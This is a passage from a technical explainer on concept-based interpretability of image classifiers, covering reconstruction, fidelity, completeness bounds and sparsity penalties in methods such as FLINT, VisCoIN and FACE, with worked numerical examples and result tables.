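A slightly wrong shade of sky adds more to the reconstruction loss than a completely wrong beak. The sky error may also take fewer concepts to correct, because one concept for background brightness can correct all 2,000 values at once. An encoder with few concepts therefore tends to record colour and background first, even if the beak distinguishes the species.

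The concepts that SENN learned on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe them as dominated by conspicuous colours and patterns, such as stripes and vertical lines. In one example, SENN classified a deer as a ship and, judging from the explanation, the blue background had counted against "deer". These examples do not show that the pixel loss caused the problem, because they are a few selected images from one network, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not train a version with a different reconstruction target.

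A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that pixel reconstruction and recognition depend on different information. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) filtered the Tiny ImageNet photographs before training a classifier on them. The classifier reached 45% accuracy when they kept only the directions of greatest variation, which accounted for 90% of the pixel variance. It reached 55% when they kept only the directions of least variation, which accounted for 20% of the variance and would therefore be much worse for reconstruction.

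Balestriero and LeCun also analysed what happens when a network trains for both aims at once. In the linear case, their loss is

L = ‖predictions − labels‖² + λ‖reconstructions − images‖²

With λ = 0, the solution is ordinary least squares, which fits only the labels. As λ grows, the solution moves continuously towards principal component analysis, which reconstructs the images. The aims of predicting the labels and reconstructing the images agree completely only if the directions that best explain the labels are also the directions of greatest variation in the images. Balestriero and LeCun report that this never happened in practice.

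The conflict was small for images without backgrounds, even when the code was only 20% as long as the input. It grew with the number of classes and the realism of the images. On Tiny ImageNet, agreement between the aims increased only in proportion to the code's length and was complete only when the code was as long as the input. A code of ten concepts is about 0.3% as long as a CIFAR-10 image. The theory covers deep networks only at the start of training or when the decoder is linear, but Balestriero and LeCun found that deep autoencoders also learned the directions of greatest variation first.

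In a network that learns concepts, the classification and fidelity losses counteract this bias, but they can't remove it entirely while the network must also reconstruct the background from the same few numbers.

### Perceptual similarity through a pretrained generator

One response is to change how the loss compares images. In VisCoIN, whose decoder is a pretrained generator, Parekh and colleagues added a perceptual distance called LPIPS to the loss. LPIPS compares two images by their activations in the hidden layers of a pretrained network, which respond to shapes and textures as well as to individual pixels.

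In the loss, w = Ω(Φ(x)) is the output of the concept translator Ω, x̃ = G(w) is the image that the generator G produces from it, f is the frozen classifier, g is VisCoIN's own prediction from the concepts, and CE is the cross-entropy between two predictions. With the weights for birds filled in, the training loss is the sum of these terms:

| Term | What makes it large |
|---|---|
| 0.5 · CE(g(x), f(x)) | The prediction from the concepts differs from the classifier's |
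| ‖x̃ − x‖² | The pixels differ, with large errors counting most |
| ‖x̃ − x‖₁ | The pixels differ, with errors counting in proportion to their size |
| 3 · LPIPS(x̃, x) | The two images look different to a pretrained network |
| 0.1 · CE(f(x̃), f(x)) | The classifier gives the reconstruction a different class from the original |
| 0.2 · ‖Φ(x)‖₁ | The concept values are large or many of them are active |
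| L_orth | Different concepts rely on the same features of the hidden layers |
| ‖w − w̄‖² | The generator's input lies far from its average input, w̄ |

The fifth term, the reconstruction-classification loss, addresses the beak problem most directly. A wrong beak adds little to the pixel error, but it can change the species that the classifier predicts from the reconstruction. The last term keeps the generator's inputs close to those for which it produces realistic images.

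Parekh and colleagues compared the reconstructions with those of two systems trained only on pixel error. Besides the mean squared error and LPIPS, they report the FID, which measures how much a whole set of reconstructions differs statistically from the set of real photographs. Lower values are better for all three.

| Dataset | Measure | FLINT | Sarkar and colleagues | VisCoIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
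| Faces | Mean squared error | 0.051 | 0.119 | 0.094 |
| | LPIPS | 0.533 | 0.688 | 0.405 |
| | FID | 30.45 | 39.73 | 8.55 |
| Birds | Mean squared error | 0.113 | 0.217 | 0.161 |
| | LPIPS | 0.712 | 0.750 | 0.545 |
| | FID | 53.16 | 51.15 | 15.85 |
| Cars | Mean squared error | 0.121 | 0.278 | 0.179 |
| | LPIPS | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.488 |
| | FID | 64.16 | 69.44 | 6.77 |

FLINT has the lowest pixel error on every dataset, while VisCoIN is well ahead on the other two measures, partly because it trains on LPIPS and FLINT does not. In a separate test on birds, Parekh and colleagues had each system classify its own reconstructions. VisCoIN classified 58% correctly and FLINT only 4.5%, so FLINT's reconstructions lost details its classifier needed, despite their lower pixel error. VisCoIN again had an advantage, because its reconstruction-classification loss trains it for a very similar task. Its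 58% is also far below the 79.44% it scored on the original photographs.

Giving the reconstruction-classification loss more weight can make the reconstructed images less like the originals. When Parekh and colleagues raised the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 on birds, LPIPS worsened from 0.545 to 0.634. They suggest that the generator may then add spurious features that lead the classifier to the right class.

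For simple images, a generator brings little benefit. On small greyscale pictures of clothing, VisCoIN had a mean squared error of 0.029, compared with 0.031 for FLINT. An ordinary decoder can already produce such pictures clearly.

### Hidden activations as the target

The decoder can rebuild the activations of a hidden layer instead of an image. Kůr and colleagues describe many post-hoc methods this way, splitting a trained network into the layers before a chosen point, h, and the layers after it, g. A concept encoder turns the activations h(x) into concept values, and a decoder is meant to recover h(x) from them.

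Matrix factorisation does this with weighted sums. In one of the ResNet50 layers that VisCoIN uses, the hidden representation of a photograph is a grid of 8 by 8 positions, with 2,048 numbers at each position. Matrix factorisation approximates the list a at each position by adding up k fixed lists, the concept directions u₁ to uₖ:

a ≈ v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₖuₖ

The directions are the same for every photograph, and the coefficients v₁ to vₖ measure how strongly each concept is present at that position. ICE, the method Kůr and colleagues use as their worked example, averages each coefficient over all positions to get one value per concept. For each concept, its explanation shows this value, the concept's weight for the class, and their product. These products describe the prediction from the reconstructed activations, so how well they explain the original prediction depends on how good the reconstruction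 is.

A sparse autoencoder has the same target but limits its concepts differently. It can have more units than the hidden layer, but only a few are active for any one input. The encoder therefore doesn't have to fit all images into the same 10 numbers, and a rare property can have its own unit without taking space from other properties in images that lack it.

Hidden activations can be a better target than pixels if the network has discarded irrelevant detail. A classifier that ignores the exact shade of the sky may barely represent it in its later layers, so the concepts need not record it. But squared error still favours whatever has the largest values. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) calls this an energy bias, where a concept's energy measures the size of its contribution to the activations. Suppose one concept contributes 100 to the average squared length of the activations and another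 contributes 1. If the errors for different concepts are uncorrelated, fully capturing the first reduces the loss 100 times as much as fully capturing the second. The paper presents this as an incentive under idealised assumptions, since real concepts overlap and a trained sparse autoencoder doesn't divide its reconstruction neatly among them.

The target can also be an embedding from a model trained on images and text. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) starts with a pool of written concepts, turns each into a vector, and approximates the image embeddings as weighted sums of those vectors. It adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that reduces the error most while remaining linearly independent of those already chosen. Because reconstruction only selects from named concepts here, it can drop redundant ones but can't discover a property missing from the pool.

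Some methods rebuild hidden activations exactly by algebra, as Kůr and colleagues point out, so zero error is possible without any learning. A decoder that reconstructs activations also outputs only unnamed numbers, so users need some other way to see what a concept means.

### How strong the decoder should be

Reconstruction quality depends on the decoder as well as the concepts. A decoder's weights store general information about the training images, such as the usual shape of a bird. If the concept values record only "crow", a simple decoder trained on squared error may produce a dark blur, while a strong generator can produce a sharp crow on a branch. The sharp picture looks better, but the branch and the angle of the head come from the generator.

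Parekh and colleagues' tests with different numbers of concepts on birds show how this affects the measures:

| Concepts | Mean squared error | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.203 | 0.624 | 6.30 |
| 128 | 0.183 | 0.578 | 8.64 |
| 256 | 0.161 | 0.545 | 15.85 |
| 512 | 0.156 | 0.537 | 17.27 |

With fewer concepts, the reconstructions look less like the particular photographs, but as a set they look more like real birds, probably because the generator produces more typical birds when it has less information about the one in the picture. Choosing by FID alone would therefore favour the system whose concepts preserve the least information. Parekh and colleagues relied mainly on LPIPS for their design choices.

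A strong generator can also limit what users see. If it can't produce a feature, such as an unusual crest, a concept for that feature may be hard to show even if the encoder detects the feature correctly.

The decoder may also receive more information than the list of concepts suggests. In VisCoIN, each of the 256 bird concepts is a 3-by-3 map of values. The classifier uses one number from each map, but the generator receives all 2,304 values. It also receives a "supporting representation" of another 2,304 values, used only to improve the reconstruction. This representation controls the picture's coarsest features and finest details. Without it, LPIPS worsened from 0.545 to 0.584. LCBM's decoder receives the 128-number embedding of every concept that is on, and zeros for those that are off (*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*).

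| System and images | Concepts | Numbers the decoder receives | Values in the original image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 3,072 |
| FLINT, CIFAR-10 | 36 | 36 | 3,072 |
| LCBM, CIFAR-10 | 15 | up to 1,920 | 3,072 |
| VisCoIN, birds | 256 | 4,608 | 196,608 |

A low reconstruction error in LCBM or VisCoIN therefore doesn't mean that a decoder could rebuild the image from the short list of values in the explanation. In FLINT and the system of Sarkar and colleagues, the decoder works from exactly the values the explanation uses, so its error is a better measure of how well those values can rebuild the image.

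### Setting the weight

The effect of α, the weight on the reconstruction loss, depends on whether the error is summed or averaged, because a sum over 3,072 values is 3,072 times as large as their average. Li and colleagues used a weight of only 0.05, but they summed the error over all pixels. With their final error of 4.22, reconstruction added about 0.21 to the loss, which is twice the classification loss for an image whose correct class is given a probability of 0.9.

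Parekh and colleagues chose the weight on FLINT's reconstruction loss by trying values from 0.8 to 20 until the loss fell by at least half during training. A weight of 0.8 was enough for digits and clothing, while CIFAR-10 needed 2, birds 3 and the QuickDraw sketches 5.

If the reconstruction term is too weak compared with the fidelity loss, the reconstruction loss stays high and the concepts can turn into class labels, as they did when FLINT's interpreter read the last block of the ResNet18. Parekh and colleagues suggest moving to an earlier layer, raising the reconstruction weight or lowering the fidelity weight. On QuickDraw, the reconstruction loss fell from 0.081 to 0.073 when the interpreter read the 13th convolutional layer instead of the 16th. A high loss can also mean that there are too few concepts, which a larger weight won't fix. On digits, the loss fell from 0.058 with 4 concepts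 to 0.029 with 25.

Parekh and colleagues warn that if the reconstruction term is too strong, the gradients can become so large that training fails. A less obvious sign would be accuracy falling while the reconstructions improve, since Balestriero and LeCun's linear analysis predicts that a large weight pushes the concepts towards the directions of greatest pixel variation.

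## Making the concepts reproduce the network's answers

A decoder can rebuild a bird photograph fairly well from concept values that point to the wrong species, so low reconstruction error doesn't ensure that the concepts reproduce the network's answer. The fidelity loss therefore penalises differences between the network's prediction and the one computed from the concept values.

### Matching the network instead of the labels

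Let p be the network's probabilities for the classes and q the probabilities computed from the concept values. The usual fidelity loss is the cross-entropy between them, summed over the classes c:

L_F = −Σ p_c log q_c

Training on true labels uses the same formula, but replaces p with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Suppose a photograph shows a crow, and the network gives "crow" a probability of 0.7 and "raven" 0.3. The two losses then prefer different predictions from the concepts:

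| Prediction from the concepts | Loss against the label | Loss against the network's output |
|---|---|---|
| crow 0.70, raven 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| crow 0.99, raven 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

Training on the label favours the second prediction, which is correct and more confident, while the fidelity loss favours the first, which matches the network's uncertainty. The two conflict more when the network is wrong. If it classifies the crow as a raven, training on labels still pushes the concepts towards "crow", and the explanation then supports an answer the network did not give.

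Even a perfect match leaves a loss of 0.61 in this example. The remainder is the entropy of p, a measure of the network's own uncertainty. Subtracting it gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two predictions are identical:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_c log(p_c / q_c)

As long as p stays fixed, minimising the cross-entropy also minimises the KL divergence.

The loss depends on which prediction goes inside the logarithm. In their formula for FLINT, Parekh and colleagues put the network's output p there, giving −Σ q_c log p_c, where q is the interpreter's output. If the network gives "crow" a probability of 0.7 and the other class 0.3, the loss is 0.61 when the interpreter matches those probabilities but only 0.36 when it gives "crow" a probability of 1. Taken literally, the formula trains the interpreter to predict the network's top class, but not to match its confidence.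 The agreement rates in the paper count only the top class, so they would not show this difference.

Using the network's output as the target also allows training on images without class labels. Parekh and colleagues train VisCoIN on batches of eight real photographs and eight synthetic images from the image generator. The synthetic birds have no species labels, but the frozen classifier predicts a species for each, and the concepts can be trained to reproduce that prediction.

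### What the loss does to the network

VisCoIN freezes the classifier, so the fidelity loss can't change it. In joint training, the gradient of the fidelity loss can reach the network by two routes. One runs back through the concept encoder into the shared hidden layers. The other runs through p, the network's answer, and changes it to make it easier for the concepts to match. Treating p as a constant blocks this second route.

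An invented example shows how strong the second route is. The photograph again shows a crow. The network gives "crow" 0.7 and "raven" 0.3, while the concepts give "crow" 0.4 and "raven" 0.6. A training step lowers a score if its gradient is positive and raises it if the gradient is negative.

| Score for "crow" | Source of the gradient | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| From the concepts | Fidelity loss, q − p | −0.30 |
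| From the network | Fidelity loss, p(−log q − L_F) | +0.09 |
| From the network | Classification loss, p − 1 | −0.30 |

The fidelity loss raises the concepts' score for "crow" and slightly lowers the network's, so the two predictions move closer together. The classification loss raises the network's score, with a gradient more than three times as large. With FLINT's version of the formula, the fidelity gradient on the network's score would be p − q, or +0.30, equal in magnitude to the classification gradient before weighting. The weight β therefore also limits how much the interpreter can influence the predictor.

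Parekh and colleagues used weights between 0.1 and 0.6 on their four main datasets and 1.0 on birds. They aimed for agreement on at least 90% of images while keeping the concepts from becoming class labels, which required the lowest weight on QuickDraw's sketches.

### How often the predictions agree

Parekh and colleagues compared FLINT's output fidelity with that of LIME and VIBI, two explainers that treat the network as a black box. LIME fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered versions of one image. VIBI selects a few patches of the image and trains a second model to predict the network's answer from them. The table shows the share of test images on which the explainer and the network predicted the same class. The last column is for the version of FLINT that explains a frozen classifier.

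| Dataset | LIME | VIBI | FLINT, joint training | FLINT, frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.6% | 96.6% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 67.3% | 88.4% | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.5% | 65.5% | 93.2% | 89.1% |
| QuickDraw | 76.3% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.5% |

Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because FLINT uses the network's hidden layers and the other two methods don't. The black-box methods also used only a small part of each image. On CIFAR-10, VIBI's 20 patches of 4 by 4 pixels cover at most 31% of the image, and LIME's 40 patches of 2 by 2 pixels cover at most 16%.

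Comparison with frozen classifiers is a more useful test of whether joint training makes networks easier to explain. If it does, agreement should be clearly higher when the network can adapt. It was clearly higher only on CIFAR-10, and on Fashion-MNIST it was lower. For the frozen CIFAR-10 classifier, Parekh and colleagues also halved the fidelity weight, from 0.6 to 0.3, to stop the concepts from turning into class labels, so either the joint gradient or the larger weight could explain the four-point gain.

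The choice of hidden layer made a larger difference. When the interpreter for QuickDraw read only the ninth convolutional layer, it agreed with the network on 78.0% of the sketches. Agreement rose to 85.6% with the thirteenth layer and 96.0% with the sixteenth, which is close to the output. But concepts read from such a late layer tend to turn into class labels.

An interpreter with too few concepts can fail to reproduce most of the network's answers. With 4 concepts for the ten QuickDraw classes, the interpreter matched the network on only 19.5% of the sketches. Agreement rose to 57.6% with 8 concepts and 90.8% with 24. On the digits, 8 concepts were enough for 97.5% agreement.

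Agreement also falls as the number of classes grows. It was 85.2% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and 80.0% on the 200 bird species, so FLINT's explanation supported a different species from the network's answer for one bird photograph in five. The network's answer was among the interpreter's five most probable classes for 97.3% of all CIFAR-100 images and 96.7% of all bird photographs, including most of those where the two disagreed. Parekh and colleagues argue that the concepts can still help explain the network's answer in such cases.

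Parekh and colleagues also examined the worst disagreements on QuickDraw, which were 141 of the 20,000 test sketches where the network was right but its answer was not among the interpreter's top three. Three of these sketches were labelled as apples but looked nothing like apples, and a statistical test confirmed that they were atypical for their class. The network had learned to recognise them in some way that the concepts did not capture. They suggest that disagreement could be a sign that a prediction is unreliable, although the prediction was correct in these 141 cases.

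### Accuracy from the concepts alone

Sarkar and colleagues report how often the concepts reproduce the network's answer and how often they lead to the correct one. Besides the datasets already described, they used AwA2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animals. The results below are for training without concept labels.

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Accuracy from concepts alone | Agreement |
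|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.68% | 90.86% | 99.11% |
| ImageNet | 65.09% | 59.73% or 58.73% | 90.22% |
| AwA2 | 81.04% | 79.29% | 97.84% |
| Birds | 63.05% | 61.49% | 97.52% |

The ImageNet row gives both values the paper prints for the accuracy of predictions made from the concepts. Sarkar and colleagues attribute the high agreement to the fidelity loss, which trains the system for exactly this measure.

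On ImageNet, the two predictions differ for about 98 of every 1,000 images, so the explanation for those images supports an answer that the network did not give. According to the three percentages, the network is right on about 54 more images per 1,000 than the concepts are, if the higher value is correct. The network alone must therefore be right on at least 54 images. The most it can be is 76, because the concepts alone would then be right on 22, which brings the total to 98. In most of the disagreements, then, the network answers correctly and the explanation points to a wrong class.

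Sarkar and colleagues narrowed the gap between the network's accuracy and the accuracy from its concepts by adding a training task. They rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a small classifier to predict the angle from the concept values. This raised accuracy from the concepts to 60.28% on ImageNet and 79.77% on AwA2. The gap on AwA2 almost disappeared, mostly because the network's own accuracy fell to 79.89%.

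On birds, human concept labels raised the network's accuracy to 65.28% and accuracy from the concepts to 62.59%, but lowered agreement between the two from 97.52% to 95.87%. This may be because the concept values had to match the labels as well as support the network's answers.

Matching answers can still rest on different reasons, which only tests of the network's dependence on its concepts can detect.

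### Completeness

Poor agreement can come from the concept values or from the small classifier that takes them as input. Completeness measures are meant to separate the two causes.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues introduced a completeness score in *On Completeness-aware Concept-based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) to measure how much of a network's accuracy can be recovered from its concepts. They keep the network's later layers and train a decoder that converts concept values into input for those layers. The score is the accuracy reached this way divided by the network's own accuracy, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both. If a network sorts birds into 200 species with 80% accuracy and its concepts lead to 60%, random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, so the score is (60 − 0.5) / (80 − 0.5), or about 0.75.

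This score uses the true labels, so it doesn't directly measure whether the concepts reproduce the network's mistakes. Kůr and colleagues instead compare the prediction from the concepts with the network's output, allowing any function of the concept values as the predictor. Their definition makes it possible to prove a link between completeness and reconstruction.

### From reconstruction error to completeness

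The proof uses the same split as before, with h for a trained network's earlier layers and g for its later ones, which output the class scores. E is the concept encoder, and D is the decoder that rebuilds the hidden representation h(x) of an image x. Kůr and colleagues define three errors, each a root mean square over all images:

- The reconstruction error, RE, is the distance between the hidden representation h(x) and the rebuilt version D(E(h(x))).
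- The fidelity error, FE, is the distance between the network's output g(h(x)) and g(D(E(h(x)))), the output for the rebuilt version.
- The completeness error, MCE, is the lowest error that any predictor can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, when it computes the network's output from the concept values.

The result also needs the Lipschitz constant of the later layers, L, which is the largest factor by which g can stretch the distance between two hidden representations. Kůr and colleagues prove that

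MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE

The right-hand inequality follows from the definition of L. If the rebuilt representation of an image is a distance d from the original, the two outputs can differ by at most L × d. Squaring both sides, averaging over the images and taking the square root gives FE ≤ L × RE. The left-hand inequality holds because decoding the concept values and applying g is one way to predict the output from them. The best predictor can't do worse, so MCE ≤ FE.

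A small invented example gives a number for each part. Suppose the hidden representation contains only two values, a for a hooked beak and b for water in the background, and the network computes

score for "cormorant" = 4a + 3b

The Lipschitz constant is √(4² + 3²) = 5. The only concept records a exactly and ignores b, and the decoder always fills in 0 for b. In half of the photographs b is 0 and in the other half it is 0.2, regardless of the beak.

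| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | √((0² + 0.2²) / 2) | 0.14 |
| Bound, L × RE | 5 × 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Fidelity error | √((0² + 0.6²) / 2) | 0.42 |
| Completeness error | √((0.3² + 0.3²) / 2) | 0.30 |

The fidelity error is below the bound because the decoder's mistakes affect only b, which the score multiplies by 3, while L is based on the direction that changes the score most. The completeness error is lower still because a better predictor would add 0.3, the average contribution of the water, to every score. It would then be wrong by 0.3 on every photograph instead of by 0.6 on half of them.

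If the reconstruction is perfect, all three errors are zero, whatever the value of L. Otherwise, the bound limits errors in the scores but doesn't directly limit how often the top class changes. A photograph keeps its predicted class if the highest score exceeds every other score by more than √2 times the output error for that photograph. With many similar classes, this margin can be small, so a modest error can change the predicted class.

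The same argument covers decoders that rebuild pixels, as in FLINT and the system of Sarkar and colleagues. Here h leaves the image unchanged and g is the whole network. But small changes in an image can greatly change a deep network's output, so L may be too large for the bound to be useful. This is consistent with FLINT's results on birds, where it had the lowest pixel error of three systems but correctly classified only 4.5% of its own reconstructions.

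The bounds concern only how well outputs can be recovered. Kůr and colleagues point out that the bounds do not establish that the concepts mean anything to a person.

### How loose the bound is on a real network

Kůr and colleagues tested the result on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They split it either just before the final layer or one step earlier, where the hidden representation still distinguishes 49 positions in the image. In each of three runs, they used half of 25,000 photographs to fit the concepts and the other half to measure the errors. They tried 5, 25 and 50 concepts and five methods, including principal component analysis, matrix factorisation and a sparse autoencoder.

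The fidelity error was 25–27% of the upper bound set by the reconstruction error when the network was split before the final layer, and 9–11% at the earlier split. At each split, the percentage hardly varied with the method or the number of concepts.

Part of the gap arises because L reflects the direction to which the final layer's scores are most sensitive, while the reconstruction errors were spread over many directions, most of which affected the scores much less. This alone reduced the fidelity error to about 26% of the bound. At the earlier split, the network also averages over the 49 positions, and errors at different positions partly cancel. Averaging left about 38% of the remaining error, which brought the fidelity error to about 10% of the bound (0.26 × 0.38 ≈ 0.10).

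A fidelity error well below its bound can still be large. For the methods with linear decoders, the typical error in the predicted class's score was about 6. If the other scores stayed the same, an error of that size would change that class's odds by a factor of about 400. Fifty or fewer concepts evidently leave out much of what a network uses to separate 1,000 classes.

Kůr and colleagues trained new predictors on the same concept values, but the best reduced the error by only about 9%. This suggests that the concept values themselves lacked information needed to reproduce the network's answers. The true completeness error could still be lower, because no experiment can try every possible predictor.

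The same analysis applies to explanations that divide a score among concepts. Kůr and colleagues consider three ways to measure a concept's contribution: adding it to an empty set of concepts, removing it from the full set, or multiplying its value by the score's sensitivity to it. If the decoder and the later layers are both linear, all three give the same contributions, which add up exactly to the score for the rebuilt representation. That total can still differ from the network's original score by the full fidelity error.

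With a nonlinear decoder, the contributions no longer had to add up. With 50 concepts, the sum was typically off by 2.4 to 4.5 when Kůr and colleagues calculated the contributions by adding or removing concepts, but by less than 0.1 when they used sensitivities. They also proved a bound on the error for this case, but it was hundreds of times larger than the actual error.

### FACE and the KL penalty

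When a bound is this loose, lowering the reconstruction error may be an inefficient way to make the predictions match. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add the match to the objective. Their method, Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction, finds concepts for one class at a time in a hidden layer of a trained classifier. Like ICE, it uses matrix factorisation, written here as A ≈ UWᵀ, where A holds the activations, U the concept values for each image and W the concept directions. FACE minimises

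½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p‖q)

Here p is the network's prediction from the original activations, q is its prediction from the rebuilt ones, and λ is the weight of the KL penalty. All entries of U and W must be zero or positive.

Bhusal and colleagues give two reasons why reconstruction alone is not enough. Matrix factorisation favours the directions in which the activations vary most, which need not be the ones that separate the classes. The classifier's last layer can also amplify a tiny reconstruction error into a large change in the probabilities. They conclude that a low reconstruction error offers no control over the predictions. This is too strong for a given network, because the Lipschitz bound provides some control, though it may be too loose to be useful in practice.

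The first test used images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly, so any wrong answer had to come from the reconstruction. With CRAFT, another factorisation method, the network correctly classified only 40% of the trains from the rebuilt activations. With FACE, it classified every image correctly in all the classes shown. For English springer spaniels, ICE and CRAFT also preserved the top class, but the predicted probabilities changed considerably.

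The full comparison used ImageNet, the photo collection COCO, and the portrait collection CelebA. Bhusal and colleagues selected four classes from CelebA, including grey hair and wearing a hat. Each cell shows the squared reconstruction error, then the KL divergence. Lower is better for both.

| Network and dataset | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 0.296 / 0.359 | 0.451 / 0.240 | 0.497 / 0.220 |
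| ResNet-34, COCO | 0.308 / 0.596 | 0.457 / 0.600 | 0.462 / 0.458 |
| ResNet-34, CelebA | 0.148 / 0.212 | 0.498 / 0.110 | 0.375 / 0.021 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.117 / 0.469 | 0.191 / 0.400 | 0.180 / 0.221 |
| MobileNetV2, COCO | 0.111 / 0.631 | 0.192 / 0.793 | 0.166 / 0.296 |
| MobileNetV2, CelebA | 0.135 / 0.121 | 0.247 / 0.160 | 0.156 / 0.022 |

ICE has the lowest reconstruction error in every row, and FACE has the lowest KL divergence. Reconstruction error also doesn't reliably show which of the two older methods better preserves the network's predictions. On ImageNet, ICE reconstructs the activations more accurately than CRAFT, but CRAFT preserves the predictions better. In the experiment by Kůr and colleagues, by contrast, reconstruction and fidelity errors fell together as the number of concepts grew. The two findings are compatible because the bound sets only an upper limit, and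 methods with the same reconstruction error can make errors that affect the classifier's output by different amounts.

Pinsker's inequality converts these KL values into limits on how much the probabilities can differ. The absolute differences between p and q, summed over all classes, are at most √(2 × KL). For the ResNet-34 on CelebA, FACE's value of 0.021 gives a limit of 0.20, so the probability of any one class changes by at most 0.10 on average. On ImageNet, FACE's value of 0.220 allows an average change of up to 0.33, compared with 0.35 for CRAFT. The KL penalty therefore made little difference for the ResNet-34 on ImageNet, although it nearly halved the divergence for MobileNetV2.

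Bhusal and colleagues also removed concepts from the rebuilt activations, starting with the most important, and measured how quickly accuracy fell. A higher score means a faster fall. On ImageNet with the ResNet-34, FACE scored 0.891, CRAFT 0.752 and ICE 0.484. When they instead started from an empty representation and added the most important concepts first, FACE scored 0.969, CRAFT 0.932 and ICE 0.908. FACE has an advantage in both tests because the tests use the same final layers that its KL penalty uses during fitting.

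The penalty needs tuning for each dataset. A weight of 0.00001 clearly improved the results on ImageNet and COCO, while weights of 1,000 or more made them much worse. On CelebA, the results kept improving up to a weight of about 100,000. Bhusal and colleagues suspect this is because CelebA's four probabilities are easier to match than ImageNet's thousand. Their main results cover only images that the network classified correctly, so they don't show whether FACE's concepts would reproduce the network's mistakes.

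## Keeping the concepts few, distinct and trainable

Concepts that reconstruct an image well and reproduce the network's answer can still make a poor explanation. Two concepts may represent the same property, some may never become active, and others may copy the class scores. Kůr and colleagues note that many methods that don't use concept labels add penalties or constraints to the reconstruction error.

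### What reconstruction and fidelity allow

Suppose the concept "black plumage" contributes 1.6 to the score for "crow". If a second concept always has the same value, the classifier and the decoder can both give each concept half the weight. Neither loss changes, but the explanation now lists two concepts that contribute 0.8 each, so the plumage looks half as important as it is. The duplicate raises the reconstruction error only if encoding another property in its place would have lowered it.

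A concept that is zero for every image also does not increase the loss if the other concepts are sufficient. Training may not make it active again, because many encoders end with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and no gradient passes through a ReLU while its output is zero.

An encoder can satisfy the fidelity loss perfectly by using class scores as its concepts, and the reconstruction loss doesn't prevent this. Scores of 3 and 5 for "crow" can both lead to the answer "crow", so the encoder can use the difference to store other information about the image, such as the brightness of the sky.

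Sarkar and colleagues use no sparsity or diversity term in their loss for unlabelled concepts. Each of their 10 CIFAR-10 concepts matched a single class, which they attribute to the classes having few properties in common. However, FLINT learned a CIFAR-10 concept that responds mainly to wheels and is relevant to both cars and trucks, so some classes do share properties. Having as many concepts as classes probably made it easy to learn one concept per class. On ImageNet, Sarkar and colleagues used 100 concepts for 1,000 classes, so classes had to share concepts, and one concept responded to tigers, cheetahs and several kinds of cat.

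### The ℓ1 penalty

The most common sparsity term is the ℓ1 penalty, the sum of the absolute concept values. It pushes every active value toward zero with the same force, however small the value is. A concept that reduces the other losses only slightly therefore falls to zero. A penalty on squared values pushes less as a value shrinks, so it leaves many small nonzero values.

The ℓ1 penalty measures the total size of the concept values, which is only loosely related to the number of active concepts. For example, the values (1, 1, 1, 1) have a penalty of 4 and (5, 0, 0, 0) a penalty of 5, so the penalty is lower when all four concepts are active than when only one is. If nothing limits the weights, the encoder can also halve the penalty by halving all its values while the classifier and decoder double their weights, which leaves just as many concepts active.

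### Entropy per image and on average

For FLINT, Parekh and colleagues added two terms based on entropy, which measures how evenly a total is spread. They turn the concept values v of an image into shares with the softmax function and compute

E(v) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

For (5, 0, 0, 0), the first share is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3) = 0.980 and the others are 0.0066 each. The entropy is 0.020 + 3 × 0.033, or about 0.12 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For (1, 1, 1, 1), every share is 0.25 and the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39 nats. Minimising the entropy of each image therefore favours a few dominant concepts.

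This term alone would allow the same concept to dominate every image. Parekh and colleagues therefore also average the concept values over a batch of images and maximise the entropy of that average. With an ℓ1 term of relative weight η, the full penalty is

L_cd = −E(average of Φ(x)) + Σ E(Φ(x)) + η Σ ‖Φ(x)‖₁

The next table shows the two entropies for a batch of four images and four concepts.

| Concept values | Entropy per image (should be low) | Entropy of the average (should be high) |
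|---|---|---|
| All four concepts at 1 in every image | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| The same concept at 5 in every image | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| A different concept at 5 in each image | 0.12 | 1.39 |

The ℓ1 term is still necessary because softmax depends only on the differences between values. Adding 100 to every concept leaves the entropy unchanged, and an image with no active concepts has the same entropy as one with four equally active ones. Larger differences also keep lowering the entropy, from 0.12 for (5, 0, 0, 0) to about 0.0015 for (10, 0, 0, 0), so minimizing it pushes the values up without limit. Parekh and colleagues report that training often goes badly when nothing restricts their size.

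In tests on the QuickDraw sketches at several strengths of ℓ1, the entropy terms reduced explanations by about one concept. This is a large reduction, since explanations in a related test on the same sketches contained fewer than two concepts on average. The entropy terms had little effect on agreement between interpreter and network, which was 90.8% with them and 91.2% without them at the usual ℓ1 strength. Raising this strength, η, from 3 to 5 had a larger effect, lowering agreement to 82.9% and 84.2% respectively.

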